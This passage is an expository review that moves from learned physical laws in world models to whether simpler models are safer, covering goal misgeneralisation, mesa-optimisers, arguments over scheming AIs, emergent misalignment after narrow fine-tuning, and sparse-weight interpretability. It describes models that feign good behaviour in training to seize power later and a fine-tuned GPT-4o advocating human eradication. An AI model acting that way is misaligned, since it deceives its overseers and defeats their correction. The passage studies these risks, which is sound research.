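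These are the strongest results under changed conditions, but they depend on the experimenter anticipating the change. Wang and colleagues had supplied no rule for the width of the particles in the cavity, and when they changed that width, the error grew 111-fold. The model predicts the wrong motion without warning, although they call this a refusal. A model trained with the missing rule succeeded.

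Building the wrong physical structure into a model can also be worse than building in none. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that hard constraints can bias a model when the assumed physics is incomplete. Wang and colleagues measured this with an oscillator whose energy increasingly departed from the form built into their model. The model went from 42 times better than a generic network to 213 times worse.

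### Correcting a conserved quantity

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) looked for physics that a network had learned on its own. Bao trained three copies of DreamerV3 on videos of an undamped pendulum, froze their weights and searched their activations for a quantity that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. The search covered polynomials in 12 directions of the activations and used no physical labels.

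In all three networks, the quantity the search found correlated at about 0.97 with the pendulum's energy. That alone means little, because the same search in untrained networks gave correlations of up to 0.91. A better control used networks trained on damped pendulums, which have no such conserved quantity, and the search found none.

When the undamped networks forecast without new images, their energy-like quantity $C$ drifted. Bao corrected the activations $z$ at every step:

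$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\big(C(z) - C_0\big)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\|\nabla C(z)\|^2}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting value, and $\alpha = 0.4$ removes about 40% of the drift each time. The correction lowered the error over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Applying the same correction to random polynomials raised the error by a median of 54%.

The drift therefore probably contributes to the forecasting error, but only a little. In one of the networks, the best random polynomial lowered the error by 21.9%, far more than the energy-like quantity did. Bao also used the same 52 recordings to find the quantity and to test the correction, and didn't test changes in gravity or length.

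### What the experimenter must know

| Approach | Needed in advance | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | How many observations determine the next one | The force and its use |
| Bottleneck | A suitable width or penalty, and data in which the relevant quantities vary independently | The quantities and the rule |
| Supervised quantities | The formula for each quantity and the measurements to compute it | The forecasting rule |
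| Correcting an invariant | That something is conserved, and a family of formulas to search | The conserved quantity |
| Built-in equations | The form of the dynamics and how each changeable parameter acts | Energy functions, damping and other constants |

None of these studies compares all the approaches under the same changed conditions. The evidence for Liu and colleagues' short context and for SciNet's bottleneck is mainly about which quantities the networks represent. Compression requires less knowledge of the law, so it is more useful when the law is unknown. When the experimenter knows how a parameter acts, there is better evidence for building in that knowledge to predict the effects of changing the parameter.

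The two approaches can also work together. Wang and colleagues wrote down several possible forms of the dynamics and chose between them with the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = N \ln(\text{mean squared error}) + p \ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of data points and $p$ the number of fitted parameters. Half of this score approximates a description length in nats, apart from terms that are the same for every candidate or don't grow with $N$. The lowest score picked the true form in all 40 runs on simple oscillators. When damping was very weak, the penalty on extra parameters decided the choice.

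The method was less reliable on the undamped cavity, where it chose a form with slight damping. That damping hardly affected a 500-step test but would have removed 99.8% of the field energy over 50,000 steps. With an L1 penalty on the damping, the method chose the correct form. In a wider test of 16 systems, the method was wrong about three: dry friction, a bouncing ball and a breaking dam. The candidates didn't include the correct form for any of the three, and the check meant to detect this problem failed to detect it.

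## Whether simpler models are safer outside their training data

The experiments on learned physics tested whether a model still predicts correctly when conditions change. A model can be called "safer" if it makes fewer errors on new inputs. People may also mean that they can inspect a system and predict what it will do, or that its aims remain what its developers intended. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a warehouse robot that has learned how boxes slide on wet floors will drop fewer of them, but it may still carry them to the wrong place, and its engineers may be unable to tell why from its weights.

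### Competence with the wrong goal

An early experiment showed how a network can be accurate without having the intended aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level.

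In the test, the coin was at a random location. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some effect on their behaviour.

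Compression can't remove the shortcut of going right while going right and reaching the coin earn the same reward in every training level. As with gravity and the spring on a circular orbit, the training data give no reason to prefer the longer rule. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test.

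Rare exceptions may not be enough to correct the agent's goal, though. If going right fails in only one training level in 10,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01% of the average reward, and imperfect training may never remove so small a loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the largest expected regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, so a level's rarity doesn't reduce its weight. The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can leave the wrong goal in place, while approximately minimising the largest regret can't. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, although they didn't always find a policy that minimises the largest regret.

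A better model of the world can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of actions and one that predicts reward. Predicting effects more accurately reduces incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. A robot that learned the true laws of motion would therefore make fewer errors, but its aims would be no safer.

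### Why short descriptions might favour search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that compression could affect whether a network has a goal. They use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a network that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. The term distinguishes the network from the training process, which is also an optimiser.

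Their argument about description length goes as follows:

1. Some tasks need a different action in each of a vast number of situations, so a list of the right actions would be very long.
2. A search procedure with an objective can be short, because it works out each action when the situation arises.
3. Pressure towards short descriptions therefore favours search over a list.
4. Training checks only the network's behaviour, so any objective that leads to good behaviour in training will do. Some of these objectives are probably shorter to describe than the intended one.

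Their example for the first three steps is a single, very long maze. Suppose the route has 5,000 junctions with two choices at each. Listing the turns takes about 5,000 bits. If a general path-finding program takes 2,000 bits, strong enough pressure to shorten the description would favour the program, even though the training data contain only one maze. The program would also solve other mazes, so in this example compression makes the network more accurate on new inputs by making it search.

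Varied training data could have a similar effect. In a toy model, Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training can apply $P$ bits of optimisation in total, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. There are $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself uses up $f(x)$, and training divides the rest among the situations. The total optimisation for each situation is

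$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $f(x) = cx$ for some constant $c$, this equals $P/N + x(1 - c/N)$, so more internal search helps whenever $N$ is larger than $c$. With $c = 100$, more search hurts if there are 10 situations and helps if there are 1,000. In this model, variety makes search worth learning, just as it does a physical law.

The second step depends on the code. Search repeats the same operation many times, which a program can express with a short loop. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, unlike the transformers in Shaw and colleagues' and Musat's proofs, so within a single pass it needs another copy of the operation for each repetition. This objection is weaker for language models that write out intermediate steps, because they reuse their layers.

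Training also has to be able to find the search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues note that the procedure may not improve performance at all until a large part of it is in place. The genetic search for a network that handles nested brackets probably failed for this reason.

Penalising computation time instead of length should discourage search, since searching is slow and using a stored rule of thumb is quick. Hubinger and colleagues warn that any network that does search could end up with worse goals under this penalty. They compare this to human evolution, where avoiding pain is quick and usually helps a person survive and have children, while working out how a stubbed toe affects one's chances of reproducing would be very slow. A time penalty would similarly favour goals that are easy to act on but were only correlated with the intended goal in training. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*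 argues that even a heavy penalty on computation time wouldn't rule out deceptive models.

Hubinger and colleagues presented these ideas as theory. They expected such networks mainly among systems more advanced than those of 2019, and noted that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser without a precise definition of the term.

### Simple goals and scheming

The fourth step matters most for a model that understands how its developers are training it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether such a model might perform well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. If this strategy works, a great many long-term goals would lead to good behaviour in training, because it would serve all of them. According to the simplicity argument, training can then settle on an especially simple goal, whereas a model that values good behaviour for its own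 sake needs a more specific one.

Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal can probably be simpler in some sense, but gives the argument little weight. A capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward whatever its goal is, because it has to understand the people it deals with. A simpler goal therefore shortens only the part of the model's description that selects one of these concepts as the goal.

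A rough calculation suggests that this saving could be small. If a model has a million concepts, a plain code can specify any one of them in about 20 bits, so even a schemer whose goal needed no bits would save only those 20. Over a million training examples, an extra loss of 0.00002 bits per example would cancel the saving. A goal that no existing concept captures would take more bits to specify, so the saving could be larger.

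Scheming also requires reasoning that an honest model doesn't need, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for a chance to act differently. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He suggests that developers could make the disadvantage larger, for example by giving models less time to reason. He still estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better-than-human model that is goal-directed, understands its situation and has gone through standard training. He bases that estimate mainly on how many goals could motivate scheming.

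Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more ways to be one. They show that the same reasoning fails for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that fits the examples can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the remaining problems. Nearly all such functions are useless on new problems, yet trained networks do generalise, so counting the possible outcomes tells us little about which one training will select.

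In the comments on the essay, defenders of the argument reply that the count should give more weight to simpler functions. Suppose every program is 100 bits long, and one function needs 40 bits while another needs 50. The first leaves 60 bits free and the second leaves 50, so the first appears in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many programs. Counting programs this way favours functions with short descriptions, so it predicts that networks will generalise. It could still favour schemers if their goals are shorter to specify.

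Belrose and Pope have a separate objection to the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could follow a very simple rule outside its training set, such as outputting the same constant for every input, yet networks don't usually do this. But this objection leaves out the table of training answers that such a network would have to store, which with enough examples takes far more bits than a rule that generates them. A schemer wouldn't need a table, because it would work out the right behaviour in each case. Networks' success at generalising is therefore good evidence against unweighted counting, but weaker evidence against the simplicity argument.

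They also doubt that an internal objective would determine what a system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Generating more plans would produce ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than clever plots against the hospital's lawyers. The example is a good reason not to assume that internal search leads to coherent scheming. But it doesn't show that such a system would have safe aims, because a hospital that never operates has still failed at its purpose.

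Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue, in part, that neural networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on subtle evidence that it could get away with misbehaving. This kind of simplicity is different from having a goal with a short description, and the two could favour different models.

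### Measuring the simplicity of a goal

These arguments depend on a measure of simplicity that applies to goals in real networks. Belrose and Pope point out that if a goal is "simple" when it has a short description, in a code that gives likely outcomes short descriptions, then calling it simple only restates that it is likely. The measure has to be defined independently of the outcome it is meant to predict.

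Langosco and colleagues' experiments come close to showing a preference for simple goals. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. The agent's choice is the only evidence here that colour is the simpler feature, so explaining the choice by colour's simplicity would be circular.

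In their experiment with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the difficulty of each feature separately. A similar experiment could train some agents only to go right and others only to reach randomly placed coins. If the difference in learning speed predicted how many randomly placed coins it takes to change an agent's goal, it could serve as a measure of the two goals' relative simplicity. As with the coloured digits, though, this measure might reflect ease of learning rather than description length.

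Adding more varied training data wouldn't work for scheming. In CoinRun, adding levels with randomly placed coins separates the two goals because the agents behave differently in those levels. A perfect schemer behaves like an honest model in every training situation, so no training data can distinguish them, however varied. To compare the two, a researcher would need a model already known to be scheming, or a way to read goals from a network's internals. Carlsmith's comparison of advantages and disadvantages and the opposing claims about inductive bias are therefore still judgements, not backed by measurements of the quantities involved.

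### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones, provides more direct evidence about unintended behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and others discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated eradicating humanity.

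This general change in behaviour could be a case of compression, because "give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", and both fit a dataset of bad financial advice. But the change could have other causes, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They then used 3,202 test items to check for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it has only learned its task. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the control models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour.

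Two other language models scored the answers. If a model's rate of some behaviour rose from $r$ to $r'$, the shift was

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 60% to 77%, for example, is a shift of 0.425. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the datasets. Capability is the average score on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

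| Model | Average shift | Deception shift | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Susceptibility showed no clear relationship with model size. Some of Ministral's large shift may come from lost ability, since a model that knows less also gives more false answers. Domingues and colleagues used adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Qwen3.8's shift may have been near zero because its adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset.

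Most earlier studies report a single rate of bad answers to a short list of questions. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on the usual eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift, so it is a reasonable guide to how much a model changed overall, but a poor one to the kind of change. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination shift was 0.18.

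The training data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Risky advice made it misaligned, and about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this and to stop further risky advice from making it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again after realigning it. Sudden changes in the direction of the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

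*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that broad misalignment generally increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. The paper also tested whether varying how the learning rate changed during training could teach the narrow task with less misalignment. On 24 questions about harmful behaviour, some runs scored up to 16 points better out of 100 than runs with a higher training loss. On all 320 questions, the largest such gap was about 2 points. None of the schedules therefore led to a clearly safer solution, although the 24 questions alone would have suggested that some did.

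Training loss doesn't measure how many bits the change in the weights takes, so this result doesn't show that models spread bad behaviour because the broad rule is shorter. Rao and colleagues used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which limit the change in the weights very differently, and the model became misaligned with both. But the two set-ups also differed in learning rate and in where the adapters acted. A proper test would vary only the pressure on the adapter's description length and compare models with the same training loss.

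One of Zhang and colleagues' results is hard to explain if models simply learn a general rule to be harmful. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Fine-tuning may partly erase earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. The model's earlier state also matters, since its activations on a test question before fine-tuning accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how harmful or misaligned its later answers were.

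Other researchers propose that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, that the model picks up the intentions implied by the data, or that the effect comes from the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that the support for each explanation comes from a different combination of models, data and training methods, so we can't yet tell which is right. Compression may be part of the explanation, but none of these three studies tests it.

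### Sparse weights and readable circuits

The case for simpler models is stronger when the aim is to inspect them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was non-zero. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a researcher to trace.

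The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it by fixing as many of the network's other components as possible at their average activations. At the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, whose weights are nearly all non-zero. Removing a circuit's few components from the full network badly damaged the network's performance on the task, so the network depends on them.

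The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or a nested list with two. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as nesting, instead of counting open brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the model would close it with one bracket.

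Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the full model made the mistake on long lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The sparse model had still learned the wrong rule, but its sparsity let the researchers see that rule and use it to predict errors on new inputs.

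Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, having fewer non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

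Making the whole network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed can make it both more capable and easier to read. The larger network takes more bits to describe, because recording which weights are non-zero takes about 4.7 bits per non-zero weight if one weight in ten is non-zero, and about 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. Its circuits are still easier to read because each neuron has fewer connections, so training a network to have a short description is different from training it to be readable.

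The method also worked less well on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and tracing each one by hand took about a day. The components that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have understood that circuit without examples of the task.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Its tests include a sparse model for code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. This extends the evidence beyond circuits for chosen tasks, but the models are still small.

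To apply the method to existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a paired model on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or the pursuit of goals. This could provide evidence about a model's aims that its behaviour in training can't, if the relevant circuits are as easy to read as those for quotation marks.
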